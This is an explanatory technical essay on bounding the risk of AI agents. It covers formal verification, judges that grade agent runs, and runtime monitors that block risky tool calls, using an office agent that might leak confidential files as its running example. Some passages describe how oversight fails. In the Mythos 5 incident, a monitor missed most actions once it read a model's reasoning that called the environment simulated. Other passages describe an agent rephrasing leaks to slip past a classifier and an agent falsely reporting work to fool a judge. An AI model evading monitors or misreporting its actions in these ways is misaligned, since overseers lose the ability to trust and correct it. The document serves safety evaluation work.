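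Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that testing alone can't provide strong guarantees for highly capable AI, because it relies on test inputs resembling those in deployment. Their proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, requires an explicit model of the environment. It has three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world.
- The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
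- The verifier provides a proof or another quantitative guarantee, which others can check, that the system meets the specification on the world model.

The AI system's outputs must pass the verifier before they can affect the world, so the system itself can remain a black box. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing what people might do without assigning probabilities, the same way a Markov decision process handles an attacker's possible actions.

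They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Component | A low level | A middle level | The highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification covers all possible worlds |
| Safety specification (0–7) | 2: ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | 4: a logical formula in which neural networks represent some human concepts | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
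| Verifier (0–10) | 1: ad hoc tests | 5: an automated search for failures that uses the system's internal states | 10: a sound bound with a proof that humans can read |

Strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, a finite amount of checking comes with a formula for how much remains unchecked, and at level 9 the verifier gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. A sound model-checking result for the office would have a level 9 verifier even if its world model were poor. A perfect proof on a bad world model may be worthless, so the levels of the three components have to be read together.

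The proposal also includes monitoring after launch. If observations stop matching the world model, a simpler and more trustworthy backup system takes over. Developers can limit each guarantee to a short period and require a new verification before the system continues.

### The dispute about world models

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that formal proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. For example, engineers used formal verification to show that internal bugs would not cause the software on the Perseverance rover's Mars lander to fail, but the proof did not cover the landing itself or a faulty transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the failure risk to software.

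Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, agrees that the guarantees concern a model, but replies that the model only has to soundly over-approximate the world, not match it exactly. A model that only bounds a temperature below 50 degrees may be true and sufficient, even though it can't predict the temperature. This also answers part of Dickson's objection that nobody can measure the initial state of a complex system in enough detail.

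The reply is mathematically correct, but whether a sound model can also give a useful bound depends on the domain. For example, the office model in which hostile text can control the agent is sound, but its bound is too high to be useful.

The two sides disagree most clearly about DNA. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying that the risk from a synthesised sequence stays below a set limit. Dickson argues that predicting the harm from a new virus would require simulating a human body, with about 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one minimal cell. Ammann replies that it would be enough to check whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. Because this check over-approximates the risk, it would also block some useful gene therapies.

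Ammann's method is much easier than simulating a body, but it addresses a narrower question. Dickson also mentions sequences inserted directly into a cell's DNA, which a test for viral entry wouldn't cover. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro, who co-wrote the original proposal, suggests an even simpler requirement, that the machine produce only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. A program can enforce this without any model of the human body, but the board then has to judge which sequences are safe.

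Dickson also doubts that AI will help in time. He accepts that it can help with proofs but expects modelling and specification to be the main difficulty. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft models and find gaps in specifications, and human experts to check the results. Even if this works, people will still have to decide whether the assumptions describe the real environment.

Another objection is that a user can't tell whether a proof applies to the system in use. The company using the office agent may reach the model over the internet, and Dickson points out that the company can't see what is running at the other end. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, which could show that the approved version is running if the AI company installs them.

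Monitoring is the proposal's main defence against a wrong world model. Ammann describes an arrangement in which the verifier only has to look a couple of steps ahead and show that a backup controller could still bring the system to safety. This suits a machine that can slow down or stop, but it is less suited to leaks, because the backup comes too late if the first sign of an error in the world model is a confidential file in a stranger's mailbox.

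Monitors can also miss what they are meant to detect. Anthropic tested an offline monitor based on a language model on the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 50% of the model's actions when it could not read the model's reasoning, and about 1% when it could. That reasoning described the environment as simulated. A monitor that compares observations with a mathematical model would not have this weakness, but it would need a mathematical model of the internet.

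Ammann says the approach suits domains with a solid scientific understanding and no chaotic dynamics. It is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, and it is not promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. A commenter on the reply objects that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains when asked whether the method is feasible, but to the dangers of general AI when asked why it matters. This objection is strong for the office agent, because it reads natural language from individual people all day.

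### Bounding harm over many world models

A company that can't name one correct world model might still be able to list many plausible ones. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare these models to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. Averaging their predictions could hide a minority's correct warning. The highest prediction of harm is always a safe bound, but it may come from a theory that the data have made very implausible.

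Their method weighs both considerations. Each theory τ starts with a prior probability $P(\tau)$. After the observations $D$, its posterior probability is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability that the theory gave to those observations. For a proposed action in context $x$, the method picks the theory that maximises

$$P(\tau\mid D)\;P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau,D)$$

and uses that theory's probability of harm as the bound.

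Bengio and colleagues prove that with enough independent observations from one fixed distribution, the true probability of harm is no higher than this bound. This holds because the true theory eventually has the highest posterior, so any other theory with a larger product must predict at least as much harm.

Suppose the office agent is about to send a contract to an address, and three theories remain.

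| Theory about the address | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belongs to the client | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Belongs to a former employee of the client | 0.08 | 0.9 | 0.072 |
| Belongs to an impostor | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |

The average probability of harm is about 9%. The method picks the theory about the former employee and gives a bound of 90%, so the agent should not send the file. But if the address belongs to the impostor, the true probability is 100% and the bound is too low. The theorem guarantees a true bound only once there is enough data, and it doesn't specify how many observations the company needs before it can rely on the bound.

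Bengio and colleagues also give bounds for observations that are not independent, and these bounds hold with a stated probability. Ville's inequality, the theorem behind the betting test for safe runs, gives one way to construct them. If the true theory is on the list, then with probability at least 1−δ its posterior never falls below δ times its prior. The company can therefore use as its bound the highest probability of harm among theories still above this threshold. With three equal priors and δ = 0.05, the threshold is 0.05/3, or about 0.017. The impostor theory's posterior is still above it, so the bound is 100%.

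A longer list of theories is more likely to include the true one. But with 1,000 equally likely theories, the threshold falls to 0.00005, and one far-fetched theory that survives can block an action. The method may then block a large share of harmless work.

All these bounds require the true theory to have a prior probability above zero. This weakens the known-environment assumption, since the company no longer has to know which theory is right, but the right one still has to be on its list. If it isn't, and the observations are independent, the posterior settles on the theories closest to the real distribution overall. Such a theory might describe everyday mail very well but contain nothing about a rare attack. Computing the posterior is also difficult for rich sets of theories, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how to collect data about harm.

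### ARIA's change of direction

The largest attempt described here to build Guaranteed Safe AI is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In its first thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to show that frontier AI could do useful work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers".

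In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then director of the Safeguarded AI programme, explains why the programme dropped a planned strand of machine-learning research. Frontier models had improved faster than expected, so many of the abilities this research was meant to develop would probably arrive without it. The programme would instead broaden its tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

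*Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the new programme thesis published in May, adds a second reason. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. It moved £18 million from the machine-learning strand to the tools. The first application is cybersecurity, where AI has made attacks more dangerous and may also make verified software much cheaper to write.

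ARIA's first applications are now in a field where engineers can define most of the environment themselves. ARIA did not say that it changed course because open environments had proved impossible to model, and it still wants to extend the tools to energy, transport and medical devices, and to systems with infinitely many states and unknown probabilities. The thesis also notes that as AI does more of the proof work, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which humans must check carefully.

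### Where the environment can be specified

Software is the clearest case, because a proof about a compiler or a cryptographic library can cover every possible input. Nobody has to know how often each input occurs or whether an attacker chose it. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of translating a program from C to Rust, the world model consists only of constraints on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can do.

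Ammann cites a programme by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. One component was seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). But the proofs assume that the hardware works as described, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting its physical properties.

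Chips are similar, because a written specification defines what each instruction must do. Aircraft controllers and power electronics depend on physics that engineers understand well, within a limited range of operating conditions. A sensor can check whether the system is still in that range, and a backup controller can take over if it isn't.

The thesis also lists supply chains, hospital triage and epidemics as possible applications. These depend on how people behave, though behaviour can be more predictable in large groups. For scientific models with uncertain causes, such as those of climate or the economy, the thesis suggests that verification may have to check consistency instead of correctness. A consistent model can still be wrong about the world, so checking consistency would not support a bound on real harm.

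In the office, the program that controls attachments is the best candidate. It receives a file's label, a recipient's address and a list of authorised people. A proof could show that it never sends a labelled file to anyone who isn't on the list, whatever the language model requests and whatever strangers write. The company would still have to make sure the labels and the list are correct. The proof also would not cover a confidential paragraph that the agent retypes in the body of a message.

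## Deciding which runs count as unsafe

Every bound, including a proof about attachments, covers only the unsafe event that someone specified. A bound from test runs also counts only the occurrences that the judge detected. A better judge can catch the occurrences that were missed, but it can't extend the bound to unsafe events that nobody specified.

### Harms that the specification omits

Suppose the company's specification forbids sending any file labelled confidential to someone who is not on a list. The agent breaks no rule if it pastes a paragraph from such a file into a message, sends an unlabelled draft of it, or tells one client what another is paying. Even three million runs without a violation would not bound the probability of these harms.

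Published checkers have similar gaps. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-support desk and planted single errors in correct runs. A checker with eight rules caught every error of four types. It missed every error of the other two types, in which the agent never read the refund policy or invented a promise to the customer, because no rule covered the order of the steps or the text of the reply. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted errors in the runs of agents that work with simulated patient records. The benchmark's own grader accepted all 38 runs that lacked a required laboratory check.

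Researchers disagree on whether blocked attempts count as unsafe. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) counts only violations that the agent carried out, while *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) also counts unauthorised attempts that the system refused. In *AgentLeak* (2026), a study of privacy in groups of agents, 41.7% of 4,979 runs had a clean final output but exposed sensitive data in messages between agents or in memory. A specification that covers only the final output would classify all of those runs as safe.

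The company could write a broader rule, such as "never reveal confidential information to anyone who should not have it". This covers more harms than a narrow rule, but judges will apply it less consistently. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of annotators judged whether an agent had respected its stated authority and safety limits, and agreed on only 128 of 160 runs.

### Harms that the judge misses

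A judge's sensitivity $s$ is the share of unsafe runs that it flags, and its false-alarm rate $f$ is the share of safe runs that it flags. If the true risk is $p$, the judge flags a share

$$q=s\,p+f\,(1-p)$$

of all runs. The first term is the real alarms and the second the false ones.

With no alarms in 3,000 independent runs, the company can say with 95% confidence that $q$ is at most 0.1%. Since $q$ is at least $s\,p$, the true risk $p$ is at most $0.1\%/s$. If the judge catches half of all unsafe runs, the bound is 0.2%, and the company needs 6,000 runs without alarms to lower it to 0.1%.

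A judge with high average sensitivity can still miss every unsafe run of one kind. A judge that catches every attached file but no retyped paragraph would score 90% on a set of 90 attachments and 10 paragraphs. If it raised no alarms in the 3,000 runs, the company would announce a bound of 0.11%, although the agent might be retyping confidential text in every run. The runs would bound the risk of attachments at 0.1% but give no bound for retyped text.

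For a safety bound, the company should count a run as unsafe if the judge can't decide, since the confusing runs may be the dangerous ones. With 60 unresolved runs out of 3,000, the bound is about 2.5%, even if the judge correctly found all the others safe. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* leaves unresolved runs out of its violation rate unless they contain an identified violation, which may be reasonable for comparing agents.

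### When false alarms outnumber real ones

Suppose the office agent leaks in one run in 10,000, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. In a million runs, the judge would correctly flag 90 leaks and raise about 10,000 false alarms. If the agent leaked twice as often, the share of flagged runs would only rise from 1.009% to 1.018%.

In principle, the company can solve the equation for the true risk:

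$$p=\frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to Rogan and Gladen in 1978. The correction works well when failures are common, but in the example they are rare. A company that believed the false-alarm rate was 0.9% when it was actually 1% would estimate the risk at 12 in 10,000, twelve times too high. If it believed the rate was 1.1%, the estimate would be negative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when $s-f$ is small, and that reusing one set of error rates for several models assumes the judge behaves the same way with all of them.

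A judge that does well on safety benchmarks, where unsafe runs are common, may still raise mostly false alarms when unsafe runs are rare. In five benchmarks described in *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), between 41% and 53% of the runs are unsafe. If half the runs are unsafe and a judge has 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate, 90% of its alarms are correct. If one run in 1,000 is unsafe, fewer than 1% are correct. Ghafouri calculates that only 25% of the warnings from the best of six model judges would be real if 1% of runs contained an error.

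False alarms mainly create extra work, because people can check them. A 1% false-alarm rate produces about 30 alarms in 3,000 runs, which one reviewer could check in an afternoon. If the reviewer finds no real leaks and hasn't dismissed any by mistake, the company can use the bound $0.1\%/s$ again. The reviewer never sees the leaks that the judge missed, so the company still has to know the judge's sensitivity.

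### Correcting the test with human labels

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, build the correction into a test of whether a model's failure rate is below a limit ε. People label a small random sample, and the judge labels the same sample and a much larger one. The small sample gives estimates of $s$ and $f$, which convert the limit on failures into a limit on alarms:

$$\varepsilon'=f+(s-f)\,\varepsilon.$$

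The model passes if its alarm rate is below ε′ by a margin that allows for chance. At 95% confidence, the margin is

$$1.645\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon'(1-\varepsilon')}{n}+\varepsilon^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}+(1-\varepsilon)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0}},$$

where $n$ is the number of outputs that only the judge labelled, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers that people labelled unsafe and safe.

For example, take a limit of 25%, with 10,000 judge labels and 100 human labels, the sample sizes that Feng and colleagues used in simulations. Suppose people find 20 failures among the 100, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The limit on alarms is then 30% and the margin is 5 percentage points, so the model passes if the judge flags fewer than 25% of its outputs. The 10,000 judge labels account for only about 2% of the variance under the square root. Nearly all the rest comes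 from the 100 human labels, so collecting more judge labels would hardly reduce the margin.

According to the paper's abstract, the method controls false approvals in finite samples. The theorem is weaker. It bounds the chance of approving a bad model by δ plus terms that shrink as the square roots of $n$, $m_1$ and $m_0$ grow, without specifying how large those terms are. With only three labelled failures, they could be much larger than 5%. If the judge catches all three, the formula also sets $s$ to 1 with no allowance for uncertainty, although the true sensitivity could be as low as 37%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations may be imprecise for rare failures and suggest exact Clopper-Pearson bounds as a future improvement.

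The experiments used simulated labels, two sets of toxic or hateful comments, and answers from the model Alpaca-7B that people had labelled for safety. The reported rate of false approvals stayed within the permitted 5%. With a good judge, the corrected test approved acceptable models more often than a test using only the human labels. In a simulation where the judge had 95% sensitivity, this advantage disappeared when its false-alarm rate reached 50%. None of the experiments involved agents or rare failures.

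Feng and colleagues also derive when the judge is worth using. With many judge labels and a large human sample, the corrected test beats human labels alone only if

$$(s-f)^2>\frac{1}{p(1-p)}\left[\frac{\varepsilon^2 s(1-s)}{p}+\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2 f(1-f)}{1-p}\right].$$

This condition is very strict for the office agent. If the limit is one in 1,000, the true risk is half that and the judge's sensitivity is 90%, the false-alarm rate must be below about one in 4,500. If the true risk is a tenth of the limit, the sensitivity must exceed 99% even if the judge never raises a false alarm. A safer agent also produces fewer failures for the human sample, so the company can estimate the judge's sensitivity less precisely.

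A false-alarm rate of 1% would make the corrected test useless here. The limit on alarms would be 1.089%, and a perfectly safe agent would trigger alarms in 1% of runs. People would have to label about 34,000 safe runs to give that agent even a 50% chance of passing. Without the judge, 3,000 labelled runs would be enough.

### Measuring sensitivity when failures are rare

If one run in 1,000 leaks, a random sample of 3,000 runs contains three leaks on average. A company that pays people to label that many runs no longer needs the judge for the test. Checking a sample of the runs that the judge passed takes as much labeling, because people must review 3,000 of them without finding a leak to show that at most 0.1% of the passed runs are unsafe.

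The company can avoid the wait by planting errors. It takes a safe run, changes one step so that the run contains a leak, and gives both versions to the judge. Suppose the judge catches 45 of 50 planted leaks and raises no alarm in 3,000 ordinary runs. If the company splits the permitted 5% error equally between the two measurements, the sensitivity is at least 78% and the alarm rate is at most 0.123%. Dividing the alarm rate by the sensitivity gives a risk bound of about 0.16%.

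The safe versions are needed to measure false alarms, because a judge can catch errors by flagging nearly everything. A small model that Mohammadi tested as a judge flagged 99% of the faulty runs and all of the correct ones. Another judge was given only the customer's request and the final reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of four types of error that left the reply unchanged, but it flagged the correct versions just as often because the text was identical. When Mohammadi gave the same model every step and told it to check each one, it caught all the errors of those four types and flagged none of 100 correct runs. That result is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%.

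The 78% sensitivity estimate comes from planted leaks, so it applies only to leaks like those, not to kinds that nobody thought to plant.

### Kinds of judge for agents

A program can compare files, permissions and databases before and after a run. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) labels runs this way, using a fixed rule about whether an unauthorised action had a lasting or consequential effect. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) takes its snapshots and logs from sources the agent can't manipulate, so a false report by the agent doesn't affect the evidence. But comparing only the start and end misses temporary changes. If the office agent shares a folder with a stranger and removes access a minute later, the final permissions look correct.

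Rules that check tool calls can catch that. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu et al., 2026) matches each recorded call against a list of forbidden actions, such as emailing a recipient the task didn't authorise. The paper compares these rules with a model judge that had the full transcript and the grading program's code. The judge missed 12 of the 27 violations that the rules found, and human reviewers who didn't know which method had flagged a run agreed with the rules on all 12. When the judge was also given the service logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. The comparison can't show which violations the rules missed, and only 86 of the 300 tasks had any safety rules.

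The methods differ in which of Ghafouri's planted errors they miss. The grader in the table compares answers with a reference and checks the orders the agent placed, while the rule checker examines the agent's steps. The table gives the percentage of errors each method caught, for five of the eight error types and overall.

| Planted error | Benchmark grader | Rule checker | Average model judge | Majority of six model judges |
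|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Wrong unit | 100 | 30 | 99 | 100 |
| Skipped laboratory check | 0 | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Wrong clinical code | 100 | 0 | 95 | 100 |
| Misreported value | 100 | 70 | 49 | 35 |
| All eight types | 91 | 71 | 84 | 87 |

The rule checker and the majority of model judges together caught 97%. Adding more model judges helped much less, because their mistakes largely overlapped.

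Researchers usually measure the other methods against human review, but human reviewers also disagree. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, had people decide whether phone-operating agents had completed their tasks in 931 runs. Pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences. Model judges got 9% to 24% of the final labels wrong, depending on the model and the method. Task success is often easier to define than safety, so both people and models may be less reliable when judging leaks.

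Newer models still make many mistakes as judges. In *DailySafe* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 matched the manual safety label in 269 of 300 conversations, or 89.7%. But high agreement doesn't show that a judge catches unsafe runs. If one run in 1,000 were unsafe, a judge that called every run safe would match the correct labels 99.9% of the time. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) reports missed unsafe cases and false alarms separately for an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5. The model caught at least 95% of the unsafe cases, but between 31% and 50% of the cases it flagged were safe.

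Long logs are particularly hard to judge. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), model judges agreed well with people on narrow questions, such as whether a coding agent had read a forbidden file, but struggled when they had to follow every action through a long log to decide whether the agent had kept to its instructions. *OmniStepBench* (2026) found 143 cases in which a judge gave credit that the evidence didn't support, often because it treated plausible text as completed work. An office agent might mislead such a judge by writing "I removed the attachment before sending" when it hadn't.

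A judge may also identify a problem in its explanation and still return a verdict of "safe". Ghafouri reviewed 40 "safe" verdicts and found nine in which the judge's explanation identified a reported value that contradicted the patient's record. Judges were worse at detecting such values when they were shown the agent's reasoning. Similarly, Anthropic's monitor flagged far fewer actions when it had access to Mythos 5's reasoning.

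For the office agent, a rule over tool calls can check every recipient and attachment, so the model judge only has to look for confidential text in the body of a message. Model judges may be weakest at this. They caught only 49% of misreported values in Ghafouri's test, and Mohammadi's step-by-step judge caught 18% of invented promises. The company should plant retyped paragraphs of confidential text in message bodies and measure the judge's sensitivity to them separately. If that sensitivity were 18%, 3,000 runs without an alarm would only bound the risk of such leaks at about 0.6%.

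## Bounding the risk of actions instead of the agent

A program can check the office agent's recipients and attachments exactly, but recognising a retyped confidential paragraph requires a classifier, which will sometimes be wrong. The company can use that classifier before a message is sent instead of after the run. A monitor intercepts each tool call the agent proposes, checks it against a policy, and either lets it run or blocks it. The company then bounds the probability that a call that violates the policy gets through.

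This approach needs no model of the agent's behaviour, whereas ProbGuard learns one from past runs to predict what the agent will do. The remaining uncertainty lies in smaller components, such as the classifier, whose errors the company can measure separately. The check itself can be deterministic. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that the same history and proposed call should always produce the same violation probability, so that an auditor can reproduce each decision.

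The drawback of leaving out the language model is that the bound has to hold even if the agent tries to leak in every run, since the company assumes nothing about how often it tries. A detector that misses 1% of confidential messages gives a bound of 1% per attempt. An agent that makes ten attempts, rephrasing the message each time, could get one through with a probability of up to 10%.

### Two messages that may be confidential

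*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind and others, describes a monitor that calculates with such probabilities. Suppose the agent is about to send a summary of two messages to an outside service, and the policy forbids this if either message is confidential. A classifier gives the first message a 0.45 probability of being confidential and the second 0.25.

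A monitor that applies a threshold of 0.5 to each message clears both and lets the call run. But the policy depends on whether at least one of them is confidential. If the two are independent, that probability is

$$1-0.55\times0.75=0.5875.$$

Messages in one conversation are often related, so independence is doubtful. If the second message is confidential only when the first is, the probability that at least one is confidential is 0.45. If they are never both confidential, it is 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. A company that doesn't know how they are related has to use 0.70. With a limit of 0.6 on the combined risk, a monitor that assumed independence would allow the call, but one that used the worst case would block it.

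When a leak requires several failures together, the worst case is that they coincide as often as possible. If a redaction tool fails 10% of the time and the agent runs it twice on the same file, the probability that both runs fail is 1% if the failures are independent. But a tool that overlooks a certain kind of name will overlook it both times, so the probability may still be 10%.

### Carrying probabilities through a run

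The policy consists of if-then rules in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones. Each basic fact, such as "file A is confidential", has a lower and an upper limit on its probability. The limits for files come from a classifier. To limit the probability that a tool fails, the company tests the tool on labelled examples and computes a Clopper-Pearson bound.

Rules for each command then determine which later files are confidential:

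- A copy is confidential if the original is.
- A merged file is confidential if either source is.
- A redacted file is confidential if the original is and the redaction failed.
- A new file is clean or confidential, depending on the command that created it.

In the paper's example, an agent redacts file A, merges the result with file B, copies the merged file and sends the copy to an outside vendor. File A is confidential with probability 0.9, file B with probability 0.2, and redaction fails with probability 0.1. If these events are independent, the copy is confidential with probability 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.018 = 0.272. In the worst case, redaction fails only when A is confidential and B is not, so the probability is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. If the company blocks calls with a risk of 30% or more, it would block sending the copy under the worst-case calculation but not under the independence assumption.

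### The exact worst case

A linear program finds the worst case by searching over all joint distributions, meaning all ways of assigning probabilities to combinations of facts. The two messages have four combinations. Let $q_{11}$ be the probability that both are confidential, $q_{10}$ that only the first is, $q_{01}$ that only the second is, and $q_{00}$ that neither is. The program maximises

$$q_{11}+q_{10}+q_{01}$$

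subject to

$$q_{11}+q_{10}=0.45,\qquad q_{11}+q_{01}=0.25,\qquad q_{11}+q_{10}+q_{01}+q_{00}=1,$$

with no probability below zero. The first two constraints make the objective equal to $0.70-q_{11}$, so the maximum is 0.70, with $q_{11}=0$.

The general program has one unknown for every combination of true and false facts. It sets the probability of any combination that contradicts the rules to zero, keeps the probability of each basic fact within its limits, and maximises the total probability of the combinations in which the forbidden fact is true. The answer is exact, since some permitted joint distribution reaches it and none exceeds it. But the number of unknowns doubles with each additional fact, from 4,096 for 12 facts to more than a trillion for 40.

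### A faster upper bound

To get an answer while the agent waits, Solko-Breslin and colleagues keep only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. They first rewrite the rules so that every derived fact depends on at most two others. If fact $t$ is true when $u$ or $w$ is, then

$$P(t)=P(u)+P(w)-P(u\text{ and }w),$$

and if $t$ requires both, $P(t)=P(u\text{ and }w)$. Both equations are linear in the numbers that the program keeps.

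These numbers form a matrix, which must be positive semidefinite because the average of the square of any weighted sum of the facts can't be negative. With this constraint, the problem becomes a semidefinite program, whose size grows roughly with the square of the number of facts instead of exponentially.

The search never gives an answer below the exact worst case. Every real joint distribution produces a matrix that meets all the conditions, so the search includes every real distribution. It may also include matrices that no distribution could produce, which can raise the maximum but never lower it. If the answer is within the company's limit, the exact worst case is too.

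The extra matrices can make the bound loose. With only the paper's conditions, the two-message example gives about 0.80 instead of 0.70, because those conditions allow the probability that both messages are confidential to be −0.10. Requiring pair probabilities to be at least zero brings the bound back to 0.70. If the company knows that the messages are independent or positively correlated, the worst case falls further, to 0.5875.

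### What the experiments measured

Solko-Breslin and colleagues used 197 recorded command-line runs from the Intercode-NL2Bash benchmark and 377 agent runs from ATBench. The Intercode runs did not send data to anyone, so they added a data-sharing step to the end of each. They generated the classifier's limits and the redaction failure rates at random, and excluded runs with more than 12 input facts and rules because the exact program was too slow on them.

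The table shows the percentage of Intercode calls above each risk limit that each method blocked. Praline is an earlier program that computes bounds by repeated search.

| Method | Limit 20% | Limit 50% | Limit 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite program | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Praline | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Simulation assuming independence | 60 | 70 | 64 |
| Best threshold for individual facts | 72 | 70 | 94 |

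The semidefinite program blocked no Intercode call unnecessarily, and on ATBench at least 98.3% of its blocks were necessary. It took 0.2 seconds on average for Intercode and 0.3 for ATBench, compared with 1.0 and 7.2 for Praline. It was slower than Praline on six tasks about leaks in cryptographic software, taking 1.9 seconds to Praline's 0.3.

Assuming independence can also lead to unnecessary blocks. In a version of the Intercode test where all input files were positively correlated, only 61% of the simulation's blocks at the 20% limit were necessary, compared with 98% of the semidefinite program's.

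These tests counted a call as a violation if its exact worst-case risk exceeded the limit, whether or not anything confidential would have leaked. The perfect scores therefore show that the fast method reproduces the exact bound on short runs, but not how many leaks it would prevent in an office. The tests also used limits of 20% to 80%, far above one in 1,000.

### What the bound assumes

The error rates measured in testing have to hold in deployment. A redaction tool tested on contracts may fail more often on handwritten notes. Each measured rate also has its own confidence level, so if the calculation uses five rates with 95% confidence each, the company is guaranteed only 75% confidence that all five are correct.

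Attackers must also be unable to raise those rates. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest that this could hold if attackers can't influence what a tool receives, or if the tool resists manipulation, but they don't test this. That is a strong assumption for a mailbox that strangers can write to. In the two-file example, a document that always defeats the redaction tool would raise the worst case from 30% to 100%, but the monitor would still calculate 30%.

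The monitor has to see every action and have a correct rule for each action's effects. This is easy when the action is copying a file. But even the simple Intercode runs contained commands that launch other commands, which the researchers had to model by hand. An agent that writes its own scripts can perform actions that nobody modelled in advance.

Finally, the policy has to specify the harm, because the calculation doesn't include anything the policy leaves out. The policy also has to cover the whole run if the company wants a bound per run. If the monitor checks 20 messages separately and allows each a risk of 0.1%, the chance of at least one leak could be as high as 2%. The company can instead define the forbidden fact as "at least one message so far has leaked".

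### Long runs and blocked work

A worst-case bound adds up the individual risks. Suppose the agent writes a report from 200 documents, each of which has a 0.5% probability of being confidential. If the documents are independent, the probability that at least one is confidential is 63%. If they all depend on the same labelling mistake, it may be only 0.5%. The worst-case bound is the sum of the 200 probabilities, which is 100%. Solko-Breslin and colleagues say their method's main limitation is that its bound drifts towards 100%, which they attribute to making no assumptions about correlation.

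With a limit of 1%, the monitor would block every outside message that draws on more than two of these documents. It could send messages to an employee for approval instead, but people who receive many such requests may stop reading them. For a message that draws on 200 documents to stay within a limit of one in 1,000, each document's probability of being confidential has to be at most five in a million. By the rule of three, showing that a classifier is this reliable would take about 600,000 labelled documents that it had cleared, none of them confidential. It would be less work to start each task with only the documents it needs.

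### Setting a filter's threshold from data

The company could also skip these calculations, give each proposed call a single risk score, and block every call above a threshold. Conformal risk control, a method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, sets such a threshold from labelled examples, called calibration data. Let $k(\tau)$ be the number of violating calls among $n$ examples that score $\tau$ or less and would therefore pass. The method chooses the highest $\tau$ for which

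$$\frac{k(\tau)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

The probability that the next call violates the policy and passes the filter is then at most α. With 999 examples and α = 1%, the threshold may let through up to nine violations among those examples. A poor risk score doesn't invalidate the bound, but it makes the filter block more harmless calls.

The proof requires exchangeable data, meaning that the examples and the new call are equally likely to arrive in any order. Suppose the company knew the labels of all 1,000 calls, including the new one, and chose the highest threshold that lets at most ten violations through. The new call is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so the chance that it is one of the violations let through is at most 1%. Because the company can't see the new call's label, the method adds 1 to the count, as if the new call were a violation that passes, which can only make the threshold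 stricter.

This guarantee is an average over many calibrations. Almost half of calibration sets of 999 examples can produce a filter whose true rate is above 1%. To be 95% confident that the filter it uses stays within 1%, the company could apply the Clopper-Pearson bound, which permits four violations in the calibration set instead of nine. With $n$ labelled calls, the smallest possible α is $1/(n+1)$, so even the average guarantee needs at least 999 calls for a limit of one in 1,000.

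The method also requires that raising the threshold never reduces the loss. This holds for a single call but may fail over a whole run, because an agent may try something worse after the filter blocks its message. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this property the true risk can exceed the target by almost any amount.

Exchangeability is doubtful for agents too. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that calibrating each step separately gives no guarantee for a whole run, and that the agent's own actions change the distribution of later steps. The bound can also weaken if the mix of mail changes, as a bound from sampled runs can, and the company then has to label new examples and recalibrate.

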